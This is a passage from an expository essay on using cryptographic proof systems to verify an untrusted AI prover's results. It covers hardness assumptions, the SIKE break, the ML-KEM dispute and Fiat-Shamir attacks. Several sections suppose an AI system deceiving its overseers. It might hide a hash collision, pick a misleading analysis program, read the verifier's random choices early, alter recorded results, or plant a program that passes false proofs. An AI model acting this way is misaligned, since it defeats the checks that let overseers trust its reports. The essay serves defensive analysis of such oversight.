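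Rogaway's strongest version requires only that someone "possess effective means" of attack, not that they understand how those means work. The means could be a sealed device, a large program or a human brain, so an AI system fits well. Rogaway also lets the procedure reset the attacker and run it again with fresh random choices, as the rewinding procedure for Kilian's protocol does. If an AI system could cheat in a version of that protocol built on SHA-256, anyone who could save and restore the system's state would have the means to publish a SHA-256 collision.

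Bernstein and Lange object that Rogaway never defines "explicitly given". They imagine a proof that goes through every pair of numbers from 0 to 2²⁵⁶ and states that if the two numbers collide, the collision finder is the program that prints them. One of the cases must apply, so the proof is valid, though far too long to write. It contains a collision finder "explicitly" but never uses the attack on the protocol, so it would work equally well for a protocol with no security. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't help, because there is also a very short proof that contains the right pair.

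They accept that a theorem becomes meaningful if its statement includes the procedure, since the reader can then see that somebody has written it down. They consider this format too cumbersome and restrictive for cryptography in general, because many standard proofs don't fit it. The rewinding procedure for Kilian's protocol fits because it takes only five steps to describe, so the objection has little force there.

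### How keyed families avoid the problem

Drawing the hash function at random from a family, as in Kilian's protocol, avoids the problem because an attacker's program can store collisions for only a tiny share of the functions. Each function has a public index, called its key. Suppose there are 2¹²⁸ keys and each stored collision works for just one of them. A terabyte holds about 2³⁴ collisions at 64 bytes each, enough for a fraction 2⁻⁹⁴ of the keys. The assumption that no efficient algorithm finds collisions for a random key can therefore be true, so the conventional theorem is no longer vacuous.

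The published functions don't fit this description well. Rogaway considers treating the starting constants of SHA-1, an earlier NIST standard, as a key, but NIST never indicated that it had drawn them at random, and they don't look random. Treating them as a key would also move the definition away from cryptanalysts' goal of publishing a collision in the one function that people use.

In a live exchange, the firm can create a hash family itself by sending a fresh random string that the prover must hash with every block. If the firm draws the string after training ends, collisions the model memorised for other strings don't help it. A public reference string can do the same for a finished proof file, provided nobody could have predicted the string during training.

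Without any such string, the two kinds of soundness become the same. Freitag, Komargodski and Pass, in *Non-Uniformly Sound Certificates with Applications to Concurrent Zero-Knowledge*, explain that if even one false proof exists, some efficient prover has it stored. They also show that for Micali's system, a prover with a modest amount of stored information about the hash function can produce proofs of exponentially many false statements. This is partly because a prover that uses a stored collision at each of 40 places in a hash tree can open the same root to 2⁴⁰ different strings.

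Freitag and colleagues modify Micali's construction so that, in the random-oracle model, a prover with s bits of stored help can produce at most about s false proofs. Bitansky and Lin's *One-Message Zero Knowledge and Non-Malleable Commitments* does something similar for proofs that keep the witness secret. A few known collisions let a prover prove only a few false statements in their system, whereas a single one would let it prove any false statement in an earlier system of that type, if that system used SHA-256. Their result relies on an assumption from *Multi-Collision Resistance* (Bitansky, Paneth and Kalai, 2017) that an efficient attacker cannot find many more colliding inputs than its stored information accounts for. The 65-byte program doesn't refute this assumption, because it prints only the collision it already contains.

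A limit on the number of false proofs does little to protect the firm if one of them concerns the analysis it ordered. The limit helps more when the prover doesn't fully control the statement, and Bitansky and Lin expect guarantees of this kind to be useful in that setting. If the firm chooses its program and data after the model has finished training, a stored false proof is unlikely to be about them.

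### A prover that knows what people do not

Rogaway argues that if 100 years pass before anyone can factor huge numbers, signature schemes whose security reduces to factoring will resist forgery for those 100 years. This works only if "anyone" includes the attacker. If an AI system found a SHA-256 collision and didn't disclose it, humans would still not know a collision, but the firm would be exposed. The problem is older than AI, since an intelligence agency could also keep a collision secret. In either case, the firm has to assume that its actual prover cannot produce a collision, and what is publicly known is only evidence for that assumption.

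Cryptographers disagree about how much stored knowledge the definition should grant an attacker. The non-uniform model gives the attacker stored information without counting the work needed to produce it. In *Another look at non-uniformity*, Koblitz and Menezes (2012) call using this model in practice-oriented security proofs "unnatural and undesirable". Freitag and colleagues explain that the model became standard because it covers attackers designed for one target, heavy computation done in advance and attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Training an AI system could involve all of these, so ignoring stored knowledge would leave out much of what concerns the firm. But if the work of producing stored knowledge isn't counted, SHA-256 is insecure by definition.

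The problem extends beyond hash functions. Bernstein and Lange argue, using standard heuristics, that there is an attack on the widely used elliptic curve P-256 that takes only about 2⁸⁵ steps, although finding it would take about 2¹⁷⁰. They stress that users have nothing to worry about, because a real attacker would have to carry out the search first.

They propose that the definition also count the work of producing the attack program. Besides the attack program A, they consider a program B that prints A, and they limit both B's size and its running time. A small program can find and print a SHA-256 collision by brute force, but only after about 2¹²⁸ steps. For a trained model, the natural choice is to let B be the training process and A the finished model. The definition then counts the computation needed to put knowledge into the weights, whether or not any person also has that knowledge.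 No feasible training run could find a SHA-256 collision by brute force, so the AI system would need a much faster method that cryptanalysts have not published.

Bernstein and Lange ask whether real attackers must obey such limits. One argument they give for limits is that people find real attacks, and people are "rather small chips by cryptanalytic standards". But they note that many people working together form quite a large chip, and have already written software that runs to gigabytes. They also consider people who build machines to find algorithms they would never have found themselves, and suggest limiting the resources used at every step in the chain.

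The size limit on B makes the definition hard to apply to SHA-256. If B can be larger than a collision, it can contain one, and training programs and their data are far larger than 65 bytes. Bernstein and Lange acknowledge that their definition isn't meaningful even for 512-bit outputs, and suggest that it would be for outputs of more than about a megabyte. For SHA-256, the firm can only assume informally that neither people nor the AI system can find a collision with the resources they have. This assumption is less precise than premise 4 appeared to be, but unlike the literal version of that premise, it may well be true.

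### A true statement about the wrong program

Suppose the firm wants to know what share of its customers repay their loans, and it lets the AI system both write and run the analysis program. The program leaves out customers with incomplete records, most of whom did not repay. It returns 94 percent, and the proof correctly shows that this program returned 94 percent on this file. The firm now believes its repayment rate is higher than it is, even though the statement the verifier accepted is true.

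In Micali's notation, soundness makes it hard to prove a false claim that machine M outputs y on input x. It doesn't cover whether M is a sensible program to run or x is an accurate record. An AI system that chooses M can mislead the firm by choosing an unsuitable program, which is much easier than breaking the cryptography by finding a collision. It could also do this unintentionally, by misunderstanding the request.

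The firm can reduce this risk by choosing the program and data itself and having the verifier check that the proof is about exactly that program and data. Reading the program is also much less work than rerunning it, because a few hundred lines of code can take a trillion steps to run. If the program is too complicated to judge by reading, the firm can write a formal specification and ask for a proof that the program meets it. Somebody still has to decide whether the specification expresses what the firm wants, because no proof system can settle that.

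All of this is consistent with the five premises, but it limits what the firm can conclude from them. The firm can still be misled even if the verifier never accepts a false statement. The cryptographic guarantee applies when the AI system proves the result of a computation, but not when it advises the firm on which computation to run.

### When the prover can reach the verifier

Premise 3 is the only one of the five that restricts what the AI system can do outside the protocol. The theorem holds regardless of the prover's intelligence and motives only because messages are the prover's sole means of affecting the verifier. If the AI system has another way to influence the verifier, the theorem does not limit what the system can achieve.

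Suppose the firm runs a live version of Kilian's protocol and takes its random numbers from the server that also hosts the AI system. If the system can read those numbers before it sends its root, the order of the messages no longer protects the firm, and the system can cheat with certain success. It doesn't need to find a hash collision to do this, so a stronger hash function would not help.

The firm's finished file avoids this failure because hashing determines the positions, so there are no live random choices to read. The firm still has to keep its laptop out of the AI system's reach. If the system has permission to change files there, for example, it could alter the recorded result after the verifier rejects the proof. The theorem would still be true of the verifier, but the firm would be acting on the altered result.

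A verifier is easier to isolate than a human judge, who has to read the AI system's explanations to assess them. The verifier is a fixed program that needs only the statement, the proof and perhaps a reference string, so the firm can run it on a separate machine without a network connection. But isolating it is a matter of ordinary security, and no soundness theorem can establish that the firm has done it properly. Faulty verifier code can also accept a false statement, even if the AI system sends only permitted messages.

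If premise 3 is false, the argument fails, and no choice of t or ε can repair it. The finite size of the machine and the fixed hash function only require different wording, and the difference between a statement and its intended meaning requires a narrower conclusion. With these changes, the argument for a live exchange becomes:

1. An explicit procedure turns any prover that takes at most t steps, and cheats with probability above ε, into a collision finder that takes at most t′ steps.
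2. The AI system takes at most t steps, including its tools, its scaffolding and its training.
3. The AI system can influence the verifier only through the permitted messages, and cannot learn the verifier's random choices early.
4. Neither people nor machines, including the AI system itself, can find a collision in the firm's hash function within t′ steps, counting the work of discovering the method.
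5. The firm's parameters and code are the ones that the theorem describes.

Therefore, the AI system cannot make the verifier accept a false statement about the program and data the firm chose, except with probability at most ε.

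## Unproved hardness assumptions and the evidence from failed attacks

The revised argument holds only if nobody, including the AI system itself, can find a collision in the firm's hash function within t′ steps. Nobody has proved this for any hash function in practical use, and every theorem of computational soundness depends on some unproved assumption of this kind.

### Why a proof is out of reach

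P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Most theorists believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it. A proof that collision-resistant hash families exist would also prove that P and NP are different.

To see why, suppose that P = NP. The firm's verifier is a fast program that checks a file, so finding a file that it accepts is an NP problem. An efficient program could then find an accepted file whenever one exists, even for false statements. Hash functions would fail for the same reason. The lecture notes *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) explain that anyone can invert an easily computed function by guessing an input and checking that it gives the required output. If P = NP, an efficient search can replace the guess.

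The firm's finite claim about one 256-bit function doesn't formally imply P ≠ NP, which concerns how running time grows with input size. But proving the finite claim looks no easier. As of 2022, the best proven lower bound on circuit size for an explicitly defined yes-or-no function of n bits was about 3.1n gates. At n = 512 that is about 1,600 gates, while the firm wants to rule out any attack that takes much less than 2¹²⁸ steps.

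Cryptography needs problems that are hard on nearly every randomly drawn input, and even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that such problems exist. It would show only that, for some problems in NP, every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs. Such a problem could still be easy on all but one input in a trillion, so a verifier that drew its challenge at random would almost never draw a hard one.

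### Five possible worlds

*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes five worlds that differ in which problems are hard. It illustrates them with Grouse, a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by setting a problem that Gauss can't solve, and then to show the class the answer. A cryptographer similarly wants problems that an attacker can't solve but whose answers the cryptographer knows.

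- In Algorithmica, P = NP or something very close to it. Gauss can solve any problem whose answer Grouse can check, and attackers can break any code. People can identify one another remotely only by physical measurements.
- In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding one is itself hard. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day. Cryptography fares about as badly as in Algorithmica, because attackers will spend far more effort than ordinary users will.
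- In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce hard problems, but he can't produce their answers. Impagliazzo considers this the worst world, since most problems stay hard and cryptography still doesn't work.
- In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Grouse picks x, computes f(x), and asks Gauss for an input that gives this output. Digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs work, and so does encryption between people who already share a secret. Strangers can't agree on a secret over a public channel.
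- In Cryptomania, strangers can do that too. Grouse and his favourite pupil can agree on a problem and its answer while Gauss listens to every word.

Kilian's protocol needs a collision-resistant hash family, which can't exist in the first three worlds because it would provide a one-way function. Nobody knows whether the one-way functions in Minicrypt are enough for the protocol. Daniel Simon proved in 1998 that the usual kind of construction can't turn an arbitrary one-way function into a collision-resistant one. Still, collision-resistant hash functions might exist without public-key encryption, so proof systems that need only hashing could remain secure even if all public-key encryption were broken. Impagliazzo thinks the real world is closest to Cryptomania as far as anyone knows, but he calls the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

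More recently, Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass showed that whether secure cryptography can exist depends on one natural problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In* (2022). The problem is finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. Secure cryptography can't exist if this problem is easy on average, but one-way functions exist if it is hard on average. Nobody has proved which is the case, and even a proof that one-way functions exist would not show that SHA-256 is one of them.

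Impagliazzo assumes, for simplicity, that if an efficient algorithm exists, the people in that world know it. Without that assumption, people could be living in Algorithmica today, and their codes would keep working until somebody found the algorithm. An AI system that found it first could cheat the firm while everyone else still believed they lived in Cryptomania.

### Assumptions that someone could refute

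An assumption that nobody can prove should at least be easy to expose if it is false. Naor (2003), in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, calls an assumption falsifiable if it comes with a public test in which one efficient program generates random challenges and another checks the answers. An adversary can answer the challenges if and only if it can break the assumption.

A break of collision resistance would be easy to demonstrate. The challenger draws a random key, the attacker answers with two different inputs, and anyone can hash both to check that the outputs match. This takes under a second and doesn't reveal the attacker's method. By contrast, some short proofs rely on assumptions that any program able to produce a certain kind of value must "know" how the value came about. To refute such an assumption, a critic would have to show that a program lacks some knowledge, which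 no simple challenge can test.

Falsifiability alone is a low bar, because a designer could assume that a new protocol is secure, and a successful attack would refute that assumption. In a 2016 position paper on cryptographic assumptions, Goldwasser and Kalai therefore also ask that an assumption be independent of the construction it supports. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) makes a related complaint about selecting systems because they have security proofs, since if any reduction counts, a proof that a system is as secure as itself would count too.

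Most proof systems in use or under development rest on one of four kinds of problem. One is hashing, which Kilian's protocol uses. Another is the discrete-logarithm problem on an elliptic curve, whose points can be added together. A computer can quickly add a point G to itself s times to get a point sG, even for enormous s, but nobody has published a quick way for an ordinary computer to recover s from G and sG on a well-chosen curve. Some curves also have a pairing, an operation that lets a verifier check a multiplication of two hidden numbers.

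One lattice problem is to find small whole numbers that solve random equations in which only remainders count. For example, if 5x + 3y + 11z must be a multiple of 17, then x = 0, y = 2 and z = 1 is a solution, because 6 + 11 = 17. Small solutions are easy to find by trial here, but finding them appears to be very hard with hundreds of equations and many more unknowns.

| Basis of the proof system | Problem assumed to be hard | Answer that an attacker could publish | Quantum attacks |
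|---|---|---|---|
| Hash functions | Find a collision | Two inputs with the same output | General speed-ups only |
| Discrete logarithms | Find s from G and sG | The number s | Shor's algorithm solves it |
| Pairings | Discrete logarithms and stronger variants, on curves with a pairing | For the basic problem, the number s | Shor's algorithm solves it |
| Lattices | Find a small solution to random equations | The small solution | No practical attack known at standard sizes |

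Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, needs a large, reliable quantum computer, which nobody has built yet. An AI system on ordinary hardware can't run it at useful sizes, so the two middle rows may still be adequate against the firm's prover today. They may not be adequate for a finished proof file if somebody will rely on it decades from now and can't tell when the prover made it.

### Every algorithm, or every algorithm that people have tried

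The soundness theorem applies to every efficient prover because premise 4 applies to every efficient attack. The evidence for premise 4 is only that the attacks people have tried and published have all failed. Impagliazzo wrote in 1995 that confidence in the difficulty of factoring and discrete logarithms was "based on our ignorance of any good method" after more than twenty years of intense research. He saw no theoretical reason why either problem should be hard, and noted that the same twenty years had brought vastly better algorithms.

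The firm now faces the same problem as when it tests a verifier on sample attacks, because it has to judge how closely future attackers of the hash function will resemble past ones. Decades of study make that judgement easier than it would be for a single verifier, but an AI prover may still not resemble the researchers who did that work.

Because nobody has proved that lattice problems are hard, experts can rebut a claimed attack only by finding what is wrong with it. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) recounts how a researcher announced a quantum attack on lattice problems in 2024 and reviewers quickly found a fatal flaw. On 31 July 2026 Daniel Simon, who had also proved the 1998 result about hash functions, circulated a draft of another quantum algorithm that would have undermined lattice cryptography. According to Keyfactor, a company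 that sells security software, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry proved about two weeks later that his approach could not lead to an efficient solution.

### SIKE

An assumption can survive years of expert attention and still be false. In 2011, David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, a method for two people to agree on a secret key. SIKE, which was developed from it, entered a project by NIST, the US standards agency, to choose quantum-resistant cryptography. Although SIKE was not a proof system, confidence in its security rested on the same kind of evidence.

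In SIDH, Alice and Bob each take a secret path through a large network of elliptic curves. The steps of the path are maps called isogenies, and each person publishes the curve where their path ends. To arrive at a shared secret, they also have to publish where their secret maps send certain agreed points. The assumption was that nobody could recover a secret path from this information.

The best general attack took about p^(1/4) steps on an ordinary computer, where p is a large prime that sets the system's size. The smallest version submitted to NIST, SIKEp434, used a 434-bit prime, so the attack would have taken about 2¹⁰⁸ steps. In a talk on *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru (2023) list an earlier attack on versions with unbalanced parameters and another on versions that reused a key. SIKE's designers had accounted for the second attack to allow long-term keys.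 On 5 July 2022, NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its project.

Less than four weeks later, Castryck and Decru published a complete break. In the preliminary version of their paper, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, they report that their program recovered a SIKEp434 key in about an hour on a single processor core. That is about 2⁴⁴ steps at four billion steps a second.

Choosing SIKE's largest parameters as a precaution would have delayed an attacker by less than a day. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) gives a time of about 20 hours for breaking SIKEp751, the version meant for the highest security level. SIKEp751 was roughly 20 times harder to break than SIKEp434 under the new attack, compared with about 2⁷⁹ times harder under the old one.

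The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC* reports that the attack combined the extra points that Alice and Bob publish with a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. The theorem was already 14 years old when Jao and De Feo proposed SIDH, so anyone could have combined the two at any time in the next 11 years. People had studied SIDH closely, but their methods hadn't led them to Kani's theorem. An attacker who searched differently, for example by trying every theorem in a neighbouring field against the published points, might have found the break years earlier.

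Bernstein points out a bias in how such selections appear. If a standards body drops every publicly broken system, its choices have a perfect record when it makes them. That record gets worse only as new attacks appear, which took a few weeks in SIKE's case.

### How much survival is worth

An assumption's survival is more reassuring when the scrutiny was more likely to find a weakness. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

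Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 assumptions have a hidden weakness. If experts find 80 percent of the weaknesses, 200 weak assumptions survive along with the 9,000 that have no weakness, so the probability that a surviving assumption is weak is 200/9,200, or about 2.2 percent. If experts find only 30 percent of the weaknesses, 700 weak assumptions survive, and the probability is 700/9,700, or about 7.2 percent.

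An AI attacker that searches exactly as people do breaks none of the survivors, because people have already found everything that kind of search can find. If it instead finds half of all weaknesses, regardless of whether people would have found them, it breaks 100 of the 9,200 survivors in the first case (about 1.1 percent) and 350 of the 9,700 in the second (about 3.6 percent). The second rate is higher only because people left more weaknesses behind. Shallow human scrutiny therefore protects the firm mostly against attackers who would repeat the same search, and it takes thorough scrutiny to also protect it against an attacker that doesn't think like a human.

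The firm can't tell which case it is in from the assumption's survival alone. An assumption has the same clean record whether it withstood a search with an 80 percent chance of success or one with a 30 percent chance. SIKE, for example, seemed to have been thoroughly scrutinized over eleven years until the attack appeared.

The example's 10 percent prior is probably too low for new designs. Bernstein found that cryptanalysts had broken 20 of the 69 systems that NIST accepted for its project in 2017, or 29 percent, by the end of the first round. He counts a system as broken if a known attack makes it easier to break than a key search on the cipher AES-128, so some of these attacks would still require too much computation to run. He warns that the true failure rate could be much higher than the known one. With a prior of 29 percent, the two results in the example rise from 2.2 and 7.2 percent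 to about 7.6 and 22 percent.

By the same arithmetic, the firm benefits if friendly researchers run the AI attacker first and publish what they find. In the shallow-scrutiny case, an assumption that survives both searches is weak with probability 350/9,350, or about 3.7 percent, roughly half the earlier probability. For example, an AI system found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, before anyone depended on the scheme, and its designers withdrew it in 2026.

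### Why some assumptions deserve more confidence

SIKE was a young design, and cryptographers can reasonably reply that its failure is weak evidence about hash functions or discrete logarithms. People have worked on discrete logarithms as a basis for cryptography since 1976. They have since found much faster algorithms for some versions of the problem, but on well-chosen elliptic curves, the best known attack using an ordinary computer still takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points, or about 2¹²⁸ steps for a 256-bit curve.

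Hash functions have sometimes failed gradually, which gives users time to switch to another one. Wang, Yin and Yu announced in 2005 that they could find SHA-1 collisions faster than the general method does, but nobody published an actual collision until 2017. SIKE's users had no such warning, and users get none if an attacker keeps the intermediate discoveries secret.

Reductions can also rule out some kinds of hidden weakness, and the discrete-logarithm problem has a simple example. Suppose somebody has a program that finds s from sG for only 1 percent of the points on a curve, and they need s for a point outside that 1 percent. They choose a random number r, add rG to the point, and give the program the result, (s + r)G, which is a uniformly random point. If the program returns s + r, they subtract r to get s. If it fails, they try another r, and they can expect to succeed after about 100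 attempts. This shows that a curve can't have a few hard points among many easy ones, a possibility that P ≠ NP leaves open, but it doesn't show that any of the points are hard.

A reduction also concentrates attackers' effort on the underlying assumption. If fifty protocols are secure as long as one hash function is, anyone who wants to attack one of them has a reason to study that function. But a single discovery could break all fifty at once.

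Prizes encourage outsiders to look for attacks, and they work best for falsifiable assumptions because the organiser can check a claimed break automatically. But an unclaimed prize may reflect a lack of interest more than the difficulty of the problem. Microsoft had offered 50,000 dollars for breaking a small version of SIKE, and according to Sutherland, the new attack solved that challenge in less than five minutes. Someone who finds an attack may also keep it secret if it is worth more to them than the prize, and a dishonest prover may gain more by using a collision than by reporting it.

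These considerations raise the chance that past scrutiny would have found a weakness, so they move an old, much-studied assumption towards the 80 percent case or beyond. They give little support to a new variant that shares only part of the old problem's structure.

### Bernstein on the security of a lattice standard

A 2026 dispute over ML-KEM shows how a description of the evidence can make an assumption sound better tested than it is. ML-KEM is NIST's lattice-based standard for agreeing on keys, based on a design called Kyber. The Internet Engineering Task Force was voting on whether to endorse it on its own or only alongside an older elliptic-curve method. A supporter of using it alone wrote that, at rank two or higher and at the chosen parameters, no known attack exploits the "module structure" of its lattices to do better than general lattice attacks. The supporter added that the underlying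 problem has an asymptotic reduction from the worst case to the average case, which the older methods lacked.

Bernstein, who opposed the proposal, took these two sentences apart in a post on the cr.yp.to blog, *Understanding lattice risks* (2026). The module structure is a regular pattern in the lattice that makes ML-KEM faster, and the rank measures how many regular blocks make up the lattice. He argues that each qualification removes a known problem from view:

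- "Known" leaves out the attacks that nobody has found or published yet.
- "Cryptanalysis" leaves out faulty software, although the reference code for Kyber had needed three rounds of emergency patches.
- "Module structure" leaves out losses in the security proof. In FrodoKEM, a lattice system with a reputation for caution, Bernstein had exploited such a loss to show that an attacker who collects 2⁴⁰ encrypted messages could feasibly decrypt one of them.
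- "Rank two or higher" leaves out the simplest lattices of this type, where a quantum algorithm breaks Craig Gentry's well-known 2009 encryption system in polynomial time.
- "Better than general lattice attacks" leaves out the steady improvement in the general attacks themselves. A 2010 proposal estimated that breaking a 256-dimensional lattice would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations, and a long series of papers has since shown that it takes far fewer.

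He adds that the claim is false even with these qualifications, because a February 2026 paper reports saving a few bits by exploiting the module structure. The structure later became a larger concern when an AI system at Anthropic found a quantum attack that exploits it, although CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that the attack needs far more resources than older attacks at real key sizes.

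The supporter's second sentence does not separate asymptotic claims from finite ones. A worst-case reduction for lattices applies only above a certain size, and according to Bernstein's post, the best complete proof for a simpler system needs a dimension above 10,000. ML-KEM's largest dimension is 1,024, so the theorem applies only to a much bigger system than the one people use. The comparison with older methods is also wrong, because the simple reduction for discrete logarithms described above works at the actual size of the curve.

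Bernstein's criticism is stronger as an account of the evidence than as a prediction that ML-KEM will fail. Kyber's designers estimated that breaking its smallest version would take about 2¹⁵¹ gates, which is 2⁸ times NIST's minimum, and they allowed for an error of up to a factor of 2¹⁶ in either direction. Bernstein reports a simple improvement that cuts almost ten bits from the gate count of the attacks they considered, which would bring it to about 2¹⁴¹, slightly below NIST's minimum. At Bernstein and Lange's data-centre rate of 2⁸⁷ operations a year, such an attack would still take about 18 million billion years. A prover would need a new idea on the scale of the SIKE attack, and the published improvements, at a few bits each, are weak evidence of whether such an idea exists.

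His remedy is to use two methods together, so that an attacker has to break both. The firm could do the same by asking the AI system for two proofs of the same statement, one that rests on a hash function and one that rests on a lattice problem, and accepting only if both pass. If each assumption had a 7.2 percent chance of being weak and the weaknesses were independent, the chance that both were weak would be about 0.5 percent. The AI system would do roughly twice as much proving work, and the benefit would be smaller if one new technique, or one unusually capable attacker, could break both.

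## Extra assumptions in practical proof systems: hashing, coding theory and parameters

The firm would receive each of the two proofs as a finished file, and a hardness assumption alone isn't enough to make a short one trustworthy. Kilian's protocol needs only a collision-resistant hash family, but it takes four messages. Designers who compress such a protocol into one file also assume that a hash function can replace the verifier's coin tosses. For years, many of them made a further assumption about polynomials to keep the file small. In 2025, researchers published counterexamples to both assumptions.

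### Why a hard problem is not enough

*Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions* (Gentry and Wichs, 2010) proved that no black-box reduction can base the soundness of short one-message arguments for NP on a falsifiable assumption, meaning one that a public test could refute. Such assumptions include collision resistance and the hardness of factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems. The result applies when the prover may choose its statement after seeing the reference string, and it assumes that NP contains sufficiently hard problems.

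The proof considers a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. This prover picks a false statement and finds a file that the verifier accepts, such that no efficient program can distinguish the pair from a true statement with an honest file. Gentry and Wichs show that such files exist if files are short enough. A black-box reduction must turn every successful cheat, including this one, into an attack on the assumption. But an efficient program can imitate the unlimited prover by picking a true statement along with its witness and writing an honest file. The reduction and the assumption's public test are both efficient, so neither can distinguish the imitator from the unlimited prover. The reduction and the imitator together therefore form an efficient attack on the assumption, so the reduction can exist only if the assumption is false.

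The firm can choose its program and data before anyone draws the reference string, but Chen and Jin (2026), in *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS*, find similar barriers in that setting if the string is much shorter than the witness. Hsieh, Jain and colleagues, in *SNARGs for NP from Unprovability of Mathematical Theorems*, build short arguments from standard assumptions and a new assumption that a certain weak logical theory cannot prove certain theorems. Designers of practical systems mostly rely on the random oracle instead.

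### Replacing the verifier's coins

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a transformation in 1986 in which the prover hashes everything it has sent so far and derives the verifier's questions from the result. The verifier later repeats the hash to check the questions. If the prover changes any committed value, the hash and the questions change too.

This lets a cheating prover retry in private. In a live exchange, a prover that passes 40 spot checks with probability 2⁻⁴⁰ gets one attempt, and the firm would notice a request for a trillion attempts. Offline, the prover can change one unimportant entry in its table, hash again and get new questions. At a billion attempts a second, it should succeed in about 18 minutes. Designers of proofs sent as finished files therefore aim for about 128 bits of security, so that a cheater needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

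Some protocols lose far more. In the protocol of Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau, a prover who knows no satisfying values survives 40 interactive rounds with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. If a hash function supplies the verifier's choices one round at a time, the prover can redo each round until the choice is favorable, which takes about two attempts per round, or 80 in total. The transformation is therefore safe only for protocols that stay sound when the prover can return to an earlier point and get new choices.

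David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the Fiat-Shamir transformation is secure in the random-oracle model, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025). Its security with a real hash function is an assumption, and Arnon and Yogev write in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (2025) that nearly all SNARK-based systems depend on it. The assumption is also hard to state precisely. SHA-256 can't be a random function, since a short program computes it, and nobody has a general definition of "random enough" that would make the proof carry over.

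### A program that predicts its own questions

Arnon and Yogev explain where the random-oracle proof stops applying. The proof fixes the protocol first and then introduces the oracle, so neither the protocol nor the program being proved can access the oracle. But a real hash function is a short program, which a prover can build into the statement it proves.

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi first exploited this gap in 1998. One of their examples is a signature scheme that reveals its secret key if the message is a program that predicts the hash function's output, and otherwise works normally. The exception never matters with a random oracle, because no short program predicts one, but with a real hash function an attacker can submit the function's own code as the message and get the key.

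Barak in 2001 and Goldwasser and Kalai in 2003 found interactive protocols that are sound when run live but become unsound after the Fiat–Shamir transformation, whichever hash function the designer picks. These protocols are contrived, and Ran Canetti told Quanta Magazine that "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way". In 2019, Bartusek and colleagues found a counterexample closer to the case of the firm's file. Under strong but plausible assumptions, they built a collision-resistant hash function with which Kilian's protocol is sound live but unsound as a file. Their result holds for a large class of PCPs, whichever function supplies the questions. Their hash function is also contrived, but it shows that collision resistance alone doesn't make the file sound.

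Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov then attacked a protocol that people use, in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025). The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, had asked Rothblum to review a draft bounty for attacks on the transformation when used with the Poseidon hash function. He replied that the wording was too loose, because the known contrived protocols would fail with any hash function. The three researchers went on to study the GKR protocol, which shows that a program produces a certain output on a secret input. The company Polyhedra sells a system of this type, Expander.

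A simplified version of one GKR step shows how the attack works. Suppose a program has two outputs, a and b, and the prover claims that both are 0. The verifier draws a random number r and checks only whether (1 − r)a + rb is 0. If the claim is false, at most one value of r makes the check pass, so a prover in the interactive protocol almost never succeeds. But if a = r and b = r − 1, the sum is always 0. With r = 5, for example, the outputs 5 and 4 pass, because −4 × 5 + 5 × 4 = 0.

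A program that computes r can therefore arrange its outputs so that a false claim about them passes. After the Fiat–Shamir transformation, r is a hash of the program's commitment and the other messages so far, and the program can contain the hash function. It can't contain the hash of its own code, because writing that value into the code would change the hash, so the prover supplies it as part of the secret input. The attack works with every hash function because it only runs the function and doesn't depend on a weakness in it.

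The researchers also showed how to hide such a program inside any task. The altered program computes exactly what the original did, but a prover can get a false claim about its output accepted. In the loan analysis that left out some customers, by contrast, the program was wrong but the accepted statement was true. Because the altered program still meets its specification, neither testing it on sample inputs nor formally proving it correct would reveal the problem.

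The firm is exposed if it lets the AI system write the program. Cryptographers disagree about how serious such cases are. Justin Thaler worries more about bugs in the code that carries out the transformation, since users would probably prefer a more efficient program to one with the extra machinery the attack needs. Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the vulnerable situations "still highly contrived" and doesn't expect practical attacks to follow. Canetti answers that programmers often adapt code to run on other operating systems, and that an attacker could slip the malicious part into code too complex to audit. Eylon Yogev believes a thief could easily use the attack to steal money. Thaler's argument assumes that somebody compares programs, which the firm won't do if it accepts whatever code the AI system delivers.

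### The designers' answers

Polyhedra quickly released a patch that follows a suggestion in the attack paper, to ensure that the program under proof is too simple to compute the hash function. Arnon and Yogev call this restriction highly impractical in general, because designers want fast hash functions and proofs about large programs. They keep the fast hash function and add a puzzle:

1. The prover commits to its secret input and hashes the commitment to get the puzzle.
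2. It solves the puzzle, which takes a known amount of work.
3. It hashes the commitment together with the solution to get the questions.

The verifier receives the solution and can check it quickly. A malicious program would have to solve the puzzle itself before it could predict the questions. The prover can't give the program the solution as secret input, because the puzzle depends on the commitment to that input. Solving the puzzle has to take longer than running the program, so it would take the prover more than a trillion steps for the firm's analysis.

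Arnon and Yogev prove this version secure in a model where the program being proved can also query the random oracle, which rules out the known type of attack. Their proof covers three-message protocols, and they leave longer ones for future work. They also warn that an attacker might still exploit the structure of a particular hash function.

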